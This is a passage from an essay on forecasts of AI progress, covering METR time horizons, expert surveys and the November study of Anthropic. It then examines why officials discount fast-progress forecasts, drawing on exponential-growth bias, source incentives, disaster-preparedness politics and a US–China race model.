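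LEAP asked its panel about the 80% horizon between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours until 8 May, when METR added Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median forecast for the end of the year as 3.4 hours. The Mythos Preview result doesn't yet refute that forecast, but it accounts for most of the growth the experts expected by December.

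The experts forecast growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months. That means a doubling time of about seven months, which is close to METR's long-run trend but much slower than its recent one. Their median date for eight-hour tasks at 80% success was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would mean a doubling time of more than two years. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent, but these suggest that the typical expert expected the trend to slow sharply. Superforecasters expected less of a slowdown and gave 2028.

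Even a perfect forecast of time horizons wouldn't give a date for AGI. Second Thoughts argues that METR's original study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, though people misread it as showing AGI within five years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows what time horizon AI would need for a company to do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

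### The November study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of AI progress inside Anthropic, after about 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that the use of AI in Anthropic's own research caused about 80% of the acceleration.

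Outsiders could hardly have predicted this acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the study drew on unreleased models Anthropic had built over the previous six months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI blogger Zvi writes that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. He adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

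METR hedged its estimate heavily. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team and quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

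The study nonetheless changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts a lot. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is now making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, an acceleration that came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They now think AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi, who had expected fast progress all along, thinks some people are overreacting and puts the chance of AI reaching that point in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

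### Why the dates for AGI are so far apart

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, which 1,580 researchers had answered in December 2024. Their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Only about 10% of those invited responded, and the sample probably underrepresents people from the leading AI companies.

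| Source | What has to happen | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 | December 2024 |
| LEAP experts, from the Forecasting Research Institute | Most panellists agree that a commercial AI system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
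| AI Futures Project, from Lifland and colleagues | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, from Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |

The gap between the researchers' dates for tasks and for occupations was 69 years in the 2023 survey and is still 56. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends pooling the answers and reporting a range, and gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, also found that researchers gave much earlier dates when asked for the year in which AI would have, say, a 50% chance of reaching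 human level than when asked how likely this was by a given year.

Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, AGI meant a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, while 52% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

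The LEAP and AI Futures Project forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. AI could replace the researchers at one company in 2027 without any firm selling a system that outperforms lawyers and accountants at a reasonable price. The 2050 median assumes AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and an unconditional median would be later.

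But the last row of the table describes AI at least as capable as LEAP's AGI, and the AI Futures authors think there is a roughly even chance of it before 2028. LEAP's experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, again assuming that AGI comes before 2100. LEAP's extra requirements about price, sale and agreement might explain a few years of the difference. The November study, which LEAP's panel hadn't seen, might explain a few more, since as late as August Kokotajlo's median for replacing human researchers was around the end of 2028. That still leaves a gap of at least most of a decade, which supports Sarma and colleagues' view that a shared definition wouldn't end the dispute.

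Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI that helps with AI research will keep speeding up its own development. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also have more to gain if people believe in fast progress.

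In LEAP's first round, panellists considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that even the slow scenario had AI doing much of the work of software engineers and research assistants, and that panellists had no slower option. A defender replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered any slower progress.

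The institute also misreported what the answers meant. It had asked what share of the panel would eventually say that each scenario fitted best, and the average expert's answer for the rapid one was 23%. The institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who was certain that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" would think it almost impossible for the panel as a whole to choose it. The institute later corrected the wording, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on the forum. LEAP's question about AGI also depends on the panel's agreement, so the 2050 date includes the time it takes most panellists to accept that AGI has arrived.

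### Would listening to the experts have helped?

A government that adopted the median forecast in 2022 would have expected the abilities ChatGPT showed that November to arrive between 2026 and 2032. One that adopted Todd's faster-than-average LEAP forecasts in 2025 would still have underestimated progress in advanced mathematics and programming. Most specialists underestimated progress on many measures of what frontier models can do. Governments that followed them would also have planned for too little, so it is hard to blame ministers for making the same mistake.

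Forecasts of faster progress were available, but a government would have had to know in advance which ones to trust. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, yet Musk, Amodei and Altman all made predictions for 2025 that proved wrong. A minister who relied on the AI Futures Project's forecasts would have become less worried in January 2026 and alarmed by November.

Officials could have learned more from how the forecasts were changing. Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, the researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 17 years earlier. A ministry might have expected the next revision to go the same way, but the direction of one revision isn't a safe guide to the next either. When Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019, the 49 whose answers they could match had moved their date from 2062 to 2076, although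 the change wasn't statistically significant.

The charge that governments ignored good forecasts is therefore weak. It is fairer to criticise any government that planned around one central date, since the experts' ranges spanned decades. How much to prepare for the early end of such a range is a separate question. Governments could also have sought better evidence. METR's study of Anthropic did more than any other source to change the AI Futures Project's forecast in November, but METR could do the study only because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic then decided what the public could see. A government with the legal power to demand that data could get it without first choosing a forecaster.

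## Why do officials discount forecasts of fast progress?

Most officials have no data from inside AI companies, so they have to decide how far to trust other people's forecasts. Some give little weight to forecasts of fast progress. They may not realise how quickly repeated doubling adds up, or may have seen too little of the best models to find such forecasts plausible. They may also distrust the people making them, sometimes with good reason. Psychologists have studied how people underestimate repeated doubling for 50 years, but the main experiments tested students and members of the public rather than officials.

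### Misjudging exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of an exponentially growing series and asked them to continue it by intuition. Ninety per cent gave answers below half the correct value. Psychologists now call this exponential growth bias.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give the example of an index that stands at 3 in 1971, then 7, 20, 55, and 148 in 1975. It multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so it should reach 22,026 in 1980. They restate the model that fitted people's answers in the 1975 study: when a quantity grows as e^(bx), where b sets the growth rate and x counts the years, people extrapolate as if it grew as (αe^(βb))^x. Someone with α and β both equal to 1 would be exactly right. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, while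 α varied a lot from person to person. If α is 1, these values of β give predictions for 1980 of about 400 from numbers and about 180 from a graph.

These were quick guesses, and people might do better with money at stake and a calculator. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, gave 569 American adults a week to answer online questions about growing assets. They paid for accuracy and let participants use any tools they liked. For one question, participants had to work out, in effect, what $100 becomes after 20 periods at 10% interest per period. The answer is $673, but someone who ignores compounding and adds $10 each time gets $300.

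Levy and Tasoff gave each person an accuracy score, a. Someone with score a thinks one dollar at interest rate i grows over T periods to (1 + ai)^T + (1 − a)iT. A score of 1 is correct, and a score of 0 means ignoring compounding. A third of participants scored 0 and only 4% were fully correct. At the median score of 0.53, the $100 would seem to grow to about $375. Scores did not correlate with education, and showing people a graph of the growth didn't help. In a later laboratory experiment, Levy and Tasoff found that people were also overconfident about such questions, even when they could use a spreadsheet (*Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, 2017). People who don't know they are making the mistake have little reason to ask for help.

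The same formula shows how large the error could be for AI. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years. Someone who ignored compounding would expect sevenfold growth, and someone with the median score would expect about 16-fold.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test whether the bias affects support for policies. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020, when American cases were doubling every three days. Participants in the first study guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they misjudged the growth itself and not just the size of the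 outbreak.

In the second study, Lammers and colleagues reminded half the participants that cases kept doubling every three days and that many people forget this. Those participants judged the growth more accurately and supported social distancing more. In the third, everyone learned the doubling time and then forecast cases 15 days ahead. Participants who worked through the forecast in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who made it in a single step, and they also showed more support for distancing and a lockdown.

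These studies are good evidence that correcting a belief about growth can change what people want done, but the effect on policy may be narrower than they suggest. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the stepwise exercise with 128 German students. The students who worked in steps gave estimates 142% higher, but their support clearly rose only for limits on social contact, and not for closing restaurants, compulsory masks or part-time remote schooling. With about 60 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Jäckle and Ettensperger also suspect that 10–15% of the American participants answered carelessly, which would have raised the estimates.

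People seem to underestimate exponential growth even when they are familiar with the idea. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports that people still badly underestimated it during the pandemic, when they were hearing about it constantly.

How growth is presented makes more difference. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, one group of participants was told that a disease was growing by 26% a day, and another that it was doubling every three days, which is the same rate. The correct forecast was just under a million cases. The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second, and the bias appeared in 90% of the first group and 67% of the second. AI forecasters usually report doubling times, so officials usually get the more helpful version.

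But people are even worse at judging the effect of a change in the growth rate. When asked how many cases a slower spread would prevent, 94% of the first group and 87% of the second showed the bias. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports a related experiment in which most participants' estimates of the cases prevented were smaller than the gap between their own forecasts for fast and slow growth. Officials may therefore understand an eight-month doubling time fairly well and still not see how much changes when AISI lowers its estimate to under five months.

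None of this shows that officials make this mistake about AI. *Is my visualization better than yours?* says in passing that government officials misjudged the growth of COVID-19, but the experiments it describes studied ordinary people. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be "another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function", but does not test this. It then extrapolates from a seven-month doubling time to systems roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030, though it concedes that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

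As that concession suggests, these experiments are hard to apply to AI, mainly because they treat whatever the trend implies as the correct answer. Jäckle and Ettensperger told students that cases had risen from 25,000 to 50,000 in three days, so the correct forecast for 15 days later was 1.6 million, whether or not the epidemic slowed. An official thinking about AI also has to judge whether the trend will continue. One who expects slower growth may have neglected compounding, or may have done the calculation correctly and then allowed for shortages of chips, data or electricity. Ministers also have analysts to do the calculation for them.

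### Seeing little of the frontier

Officials may also doubt a forecast because it doesn't fit the AI they have used. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector in adopting AI, and that it needs more technical staff and easier procurement. Slow adoption leaves officials' tools further behind when models improve quickly. If time horizons double every four months, a tool based on the best model from a year ago has one-eighth the time horizon of today's best model. An official who has used only that tool may judge forecasts by what AI could do a year ago.

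Members of Congress also have less in-house advice than they once did. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had studied new technologies for members since the 1970s. Members can still turn to the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office, which now does technology assessments. But those without technical staff are more likely to depend on what companies and campaigners tell them.

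The uneven abilities of AI models can mislead even officials who use the latest ones. A person who can't count the objects in a picture probably can't do expert mathematics either, but an AI model may be able to. An official who sees a model fail at something simple may conclude that AI in general has reached a limit, even though the failure reveals little about how well the model does mathematics or coding. Someone who sees a model solve a very hard mathematics problem may make the opposite mistake and assume that it can manage an office.

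Some of the disappointment is justified, because the headline figures measure success at a rate too low for most government work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes this point about METR's 50% horizons, citing an analysis by Toby Ord in which success falls exponentially as tasks get longer. On that assumption, a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. A benefits office that needs almost every case to be right would find the model much less useful than the 16-hour figure suggests. Its staff would be right about the model's usefulness for their own work, but they could still be wrong about the trend, because on Ord's assumption the 99% horizon doubles as often as the 50% horizon.

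Seeing little of frontier AI plausibly makes officials more doubtful of fast progress, but nobody seems to have shown this. Forethought's argument is about how much the government uses AI, and heavy users might notice its limits more than its progress. Seeing more doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. AISI still had to shorten its estimated doubling time for cyber tasks, and METR's team hadn't expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic. Close access did help both organisations correct their views.

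### When the messenger has a stake

Officials without access to the models have to rely on people who have it, and most of those people work for AI companies, which can attract more investment if progress looks fast. For this reason, some Republicans have dismissed warnings about AI as a money grab. A calculation with invented numbers shows why dismissing the warnings is more defensible than it sounds.

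Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress will be fast. A company then warns that it will be. The official believes that the company would give this warning with probability 0.9 if it were true, and with probability 0.6 if it were false, because the warning is good for business. By Bayes' rule, which says how a belief should change with new evidence, the chance of fast progress is now

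(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%.

The warning has hardly changed the official's mind. If a disinterested source would give the same warning with probability 0.9 when it is true and only 0.1 when it is false, the same calculation gives 0.09 / 0.18, or 50%. How much a warning changes the official's belief depends on the ratio between those two probabilities. The ratio is 9 for the disinterested source and only 1.5 for the company, because the company is more likely to give a false warning and no more likely to give a true one.

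| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if progress will be fast | Chance of warning if it won't | Belief after the warning, starting from 10% | Belief after the warning, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that gains from it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 50% |
| Disinterested source | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 86% |
| Employee who loses money by it | 0.3 | 0.03 | 53% | 87% |

It is rational for officials to discount a company's warning of fast progress to the extent that the company would have given it anyway. But the warning shouldn't make them more confident that progress will be slow. An official who hears it and lowers their estimate of the chance of fast progress from 10% to 5% has made a mistake, unless companies are somehow less likely to give the warning when it is true. Silence should lower the estimate, to about 3% with these numbers, because a silent company has passed up an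 easy chance to promote itself.

The same warning from several companies should count for less than it may seem to. If five companies reached their views independently, and each was 1.5 times as likely to give the warning if it was true as if it was false, together they would raise a 10% belief to about 46%. But the companies compete for the same investors and read the same research. If they would all give the warning for the same commercial reason, the last four warnings add almost nothing to the first.

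The official also has to estimate how much a false warning would benefit the company, which depends on what the company claims. A company that says its next model will transform the economy may attract money, while one that says its next model may be dangerous and asks for restrictions could lose money. The official should usually discount the claim of danger less, unless the restrictions would mostly burden smaller rivals or, as the AI Now Institute argues, talk of danger also makes the product look powerful. Evidence that outsiders can check should also be discounted less. If an independent evaluator runs the tests, the company's motives matter only where it controls what the evaluator can see or publish.

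A warning that costs the speaker money should count for more because fewer people would give up money to say something they didn't believe. The employee in the table is much less likely than the company to warn of fast progress, even when progress really will be fast. But the employee would almost never give that warning if progress were going to be slow, so it is slightly more persuasive than the disinterested source's. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 to warn about AI, gave up his equity in the company, so officials could not reasonably treat his warning as a sales pitch.

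Officials could still think he was mistaken. Giving up money is evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to join a company that often talks about the dangers of AI, so several worried employees are weaker evidence than the same number of worried people chosen at random.

The calculation shows how a careful official could discount a company's warning, but officials may not reason this way. Nobody has published estimates of the probabilities they have in mind. A politician who already opposes regulation may question a company's motives as a convenient way to reject its warning, and may readily believe the same company when it promises jobs.

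### Extreme claims and false alarms

An official may also think less of someone for making an extreme prediction. A Democratic ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on a congressional committee, spoke to Solender anonymously. The lawmaker thought Coxon was wrong and said that anyone who brought "extreme predictions like that usually undermines their credibility".

This reaction can be rational too. Suppose an official thinks a predicted catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, and that the person predicting it is equally likely to be a careful speaker or an alarmist. A careful speaker would have a 90% chance of making the prediction if it were true and a 5% chance if it were false, while an alarmist would have a 90% chance either way. After hearing the prediction, the official should raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to about 2%, but lower their estimate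 of the chance that the speaker is careful from 50% to about 6%. The official then has good reason to pay less attention to this speaker in future, even on subjects the speaker may know well.

That result depends heavily on the starting estimate of 1%. An official who started at 30% would end up at 45%, and would put the chance that the speaker was careful at 25%. The less likely an official thinks a catastrophe is, the more trust a speaker loses by warning of it. This is reasonable if the official's starting estimate is sound. If it's far too low, the official will trust people less for being right, and those people will then find the official harder to persuade.

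Failed predictions damage a speaker's credibility more directly, and officials have reason to remember the ones that company leaders made for 2025. But if Todd is right that company leaders' predictions tend to come true late, officials can assume a later date instead of ignoring the forecast.

Officials should also be careful about calling a forecast a false alarm. Coxon claimed that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. If everyone is still alive in 2030, that won't show he was wrong, just as a dry day doesn't refute a 20% chance of rain. Many dry days after such forecasts would count against the forecaster, but there are too few forecasts of unprecedented events to test them this way.

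Experts have underestimated the speed of AI progress more often than they have overestimated it, and they should lose some credibility for those errors too. The underestimates are easier to miss because they usually appear as survey medians, whereas the failed predictions of rapid progress came from famous people. An official who remembers only the famous failures will probably conclude that forecasts of AI progress are usually too fast.

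The anonymous lawmaker is one person, though, and was reacting to a prediction of human extinction, not a forecast of how fast models will improve. Dozens of other members responded to the same warnings by calling for action. Extreme claims may make some officials stop listening and others pay attention, and nobody has measured which reaction is more common.

### Bias or sound scepticism?

Much of these officials' apparent bias could be sound scepticism. Experts disagree widely about AI progress, and accepting one confident forecast as settled would be a worse mistake than doubting them all.

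Researchers disagree even about the shape of the trend. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data don't support exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and later levels off, and found that the inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

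Results since Ge and colleagues published their paper in February 2026 count against its sigmoid fit. The simplest kind of sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point, so a time horizon following such a curve could at most double afterwards. METR's estimates have risen from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview. The newer figure is uncertain, and a different S-shaped curve could still fit, but an official who relied on this paper to expect an early slowdown would have been too confident. Even so, the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so the data can't show when a slowdown will come.

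Specialists in AI policy disagree about the consequences too. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 29 European experts, including some from the European Commission and Parliament. Most of the 22 who answered the first round expected significant changes and risks within two decades, but only 36% expected the changes to be transformative and only 18% (four people) expected the risks to be extreme. A sample this small is weak evidence of what experts in general think, but it does show that an official could have consulted well-informed people and not been greatly alarmed.

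Researchers could better separate bias from scepticism by asking officials where a trend would lead if it continued and then, separately, how likely it is to continue. An official who gets the first answer badly wrong has misjudged exponential growth, while one who gets it right but thinks the trend is unlikely to continue is doubting the forecast, and may have good reasons. Researchers could also give officials the same warning from different sources, to see whether they discount a company's word by a sensible amount or ignore it altogether.

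Until someone does this, it's better to judge officials' scepticism by how they treat the evidence. A sound sceptic is as critical of forecasts that progress will stall as of forecasts that it will speed up, and revises their view when independent test results come in. They also want better evidence, since an official who can't trust the companies has more need of advisers who can check the companies' claims. The anonymous lawmaker accepted that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI, but thought it "would be a waste" for their own staff to study it in depth when a proposed select committee could do the work. Sharing the work this way could be sensible, but Congress had not yet set up the committee, and in the meantime the lawmaker was rejecting a warning without the staff to check it.

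## Why might officials who accept the forecasts still not act?

An official who accepts a forecast of fast AI progress may still not act, because acting could lose votes, donations or an advantage over China, while doing nothing carries little penalty until something goes wrong. US disaster policy may be a similar case. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, according to Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. Disbelief can't explain the gap, because nobody doubts that hurricanes and floods will return.

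### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra looked for an explanation in election results, testing whether the president's party did better in a county after the government spent more on disasters there. They compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,100 US counties with the vote for the president's party in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for fixed differences between counties, national changes from one election to the next, disaster damage and each county's previous vote.

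Spending on disaster relief won votes for the incumbent party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

Even large projects didn't win votes, and neither did projects that began and ended within one presidential term. This suggests that the cause wasn't voters overlooking small projects or presidents leaving office before projects were finished. The form of the money seemed to matter more. Payments to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, won votes, whereas relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, did not. If voters mainly reward money that reaches them personally, AI safety rules would probably win few votes, because they would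 protect everyone a little without paying anyone.

Preparedness spending appears to have saved much more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a 1% increase in this spending, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following four-year election cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million. That is a saving of $7.37 per dollar spent. Projects such as flood defences keep reducing damage after that. If they lose 6% of their value each year and future savings are discounted by 4% a year, as Healy and Malhotra assume, the total saving is about $15 per dollar.

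The $15 figure is uncertain. The margin of error on the 0.105% alone puts the four-year saving anywhere from about $1.60 to $13, though even $1.60 is more than the dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra also point out that their estimate is an average. If the government already funds the most urgent projects, the next one will save less. But they count only damage to property and crops, so any lives saved would be an additional benefit.

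Federal spending shifted away from preparedness, consistent with these incentives. The government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election, but only about five cents before the 2004 election. Officials at the federal disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that this was partly because critics of its response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on its failure to help victims afterwards. Malhotra later argued in Good Authority that the same incentives had left the United States poorly prepared for a pandemic.

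### Why rational voters might punish prevention

Spending on prevention can lose votes even when voters aren't short-sighted. Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) presents a mathematical model of elections in which fully rational voters know that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters. These voters still re-elect the incumbents at very high rates, and would punish one who spent more.

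In the model, prevention must be paid for now, its benefits arrive over time, and voters don't know politicians' motives. Suppose a mayor proposes an expensive flood barrier. The mayor may want to protect the town or to reward a friendly contractor, and the next election will probably come before the next big flood, so voters have to guess the motive from the proposal. If they think self-serving politicians are more likely than honest ones to spend heavily, they will think less of any politician who does. Honest politicians can foresee this and spend less, which makes heavy spenders more likely to be self-serving, as voters suspected.

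Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose 80% of politicians are honest and 20% are self-serving. Honest incumbents fear the voters' reaction and increase prevention spending only 5% of the time, while self-serving ones do so 60% of the time. Among incumbents who spend more, the share who are self-serving is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 75%.

Among incumbents who don't spend more on prevention, 0.08 / 0.84, or about 10%, are self-serving, compared with 20% of challengers. Voters who want an honest politician should therefore keep these incumbents and replace those who spent more. In this example, 84% of incumbents hold back and keep their jobs, even though voters would be better off with more prevention.

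That outcome depends on what voters expect. If honest incumbents spent more as often as self-serving ones, voters could infer nothing about motives from the spending and would have no reason to punish it. It would also help if politicians couldn't profit from prevention. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes an experimental game in which leaders told citizens the cost of preventing a disaster and could exaggerate it. Citizens contributed less when leaders gained from the exaggeration.

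A politician who proposes licences for frontier models could face the same suspicion. The licences might prevent a catastrophe, or they might protect the largest AI companies from smaller competitors, and voters can't easily tell which the politician intends. But Gailmard and Patty's model shows only that rational voters could behave this way, and surveys give some reason to doubt that actual voters do.

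### Do officials misjudge their voters?

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% wanted the government to give priority to disaster prevention and only 20% chose disaster relief. Strong majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention, which is some evidence against a theory based on suspicion of politicians. A second survey in 2023, when fewer people were thinking about COVID-19, produced similar results.

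Gilens and colleagues also described hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more disaster spending. Respondents rewarded extra spending on prevention 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief. Voters also seem to support preparedness, at least when they vote on it directly. Between 1990 and 2022, they approved nine of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness put forward by legislatures, or 82%, compared with 75% of all state referendums put forward by legislatures over a similar period. But 11 is a small sample, and some of these votes followed a disaster.

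These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what each governor had spent, but real voters rarely know this. Voters may want prevention and still give no credit for it because they never hear that it happened. Their support for prevention therefore does little to help an official win re-election unless the official can also publicise the work.

Some officials may recognise the danger but underestimate how much voters want to prepare for it. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that state legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness, but that voters want more money for both.

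Short, who co-wrote the 2021 survey, thinks officials who expect voters to punish prevention spending are wrong, but he attaches conditions. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he says a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support the project, and officials explain what losses it would prevent. Support from both parties is hard to get for American AI policy, since Democrats mostly want more guardrails and Republicans fewer. Explaining the losses is also harder for AI than for floods, which voters have seen.

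### A few companies pay and everyone benefits

Taxpayers share the cost of disaster preparedness, so few have much reason to organise against it, but the direct costs of rules for frontier models would fall on a handful of companies. Suppose a rule costs five companies $1 billion each and brings expected benefits of $20 billion, spread over 340 million Americans. The rule is worth four times what it costs, but each American gains only about $59, so almost nobody would take a day off work to defend it. Each company could sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars to stop it.

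The benefits are also invisible if the rule works. When a government makes a company fix a model that would otherwise have helped someone attack a power grid, no attack takes place. The company can say the fix was unnecessary, and voters cannot see what would have happened without it. Healy and Malhotra suggest the same problem may be one reason voters ignore preparedness.

AI companies and investors organised early for the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour light regulation, and its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Neither figure is a campaign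 total. The donations show how much the donors thought was at stake, but not whether the money changed any votes, since donors often support candidates who already agree with them.

At least one AI company has also asked for regulation. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, and that it would support global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that the company emailed congressional offices the same day, urging them to act. A company may want a law because it fears its own technology, because its competitors would have to obey the law too, or because a mild law now could prevent a stricter one later. Legislators can't tell which until they see what the company says about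 a specific bill. Whatever its motive, OpenAI's request makes it harder for a legislator to argue that rules would ruin the industry.

### The race with China

People who oppose restraint because of China often expect AI to progress quickly. They think the country with the best AI will gain a large and perhaps lasting military and economic advantage, and that the Chinese government would use that advantage against the United States and its allies. Because American rules bind only American companies, they believe a slowdown would leave the dangers of advanced AI in place and hand control of the technology to a government they trust much less. For the same reason, some want fewer barriers between AI companies and the American armed forces. The January 2026 review of Congress members' statements found that some took AGI seriously only because of this rivalry.

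The argument can be written as a simple game. Suppose the United States and China can each restrain their AI companies or race. A country that races while the other holds back gains a lead worth L, and the other country loses the same amount. Each country that races also imposes an expected loss of H on both, through accidents or loss of control. With L at 10 and H at 2, these are the results for the United States:

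| | China restrains its companies | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States restrains its companies | 0 | −12 |
| The United States races | 8 | −4 |

Whatever China does, the United States is 8 points better off if it races. The same is true for China, so both race and end up at −4, although each would have preferred 0.

The advantage of racing is always L − H, so believing that AI is progressing faster can make an official either more or less willing to race. If faster progress raises the value of a lead from 10 to 20 and changes nothing else, the advantage of racing grows from 8 to 18. If it also raises the risk of losing control of AI enough that H exceeds L, each country does better to hold back even if the other races. An official who learns only that AI is improving quickly may therefore become less willing to accept restraint. Those who want to race and those who want to slow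 down disagree largely about how dangerous advanced AI is, and a better forecast of its capabilities won't settle that.

The usual reply is that the United States and China could agree to hold back together. Some people who want America to win the commercial race also favour a narrow agreement with China on superintelligence, provided that each side can verify what the other is doing. Verification matters because either country could gain 8 points by cheating. Suppose the other country detects cheating with probability q, early enough to catch up, and then both race. The expected value of cheating is

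(1 − q)(L − H) − 2qH,

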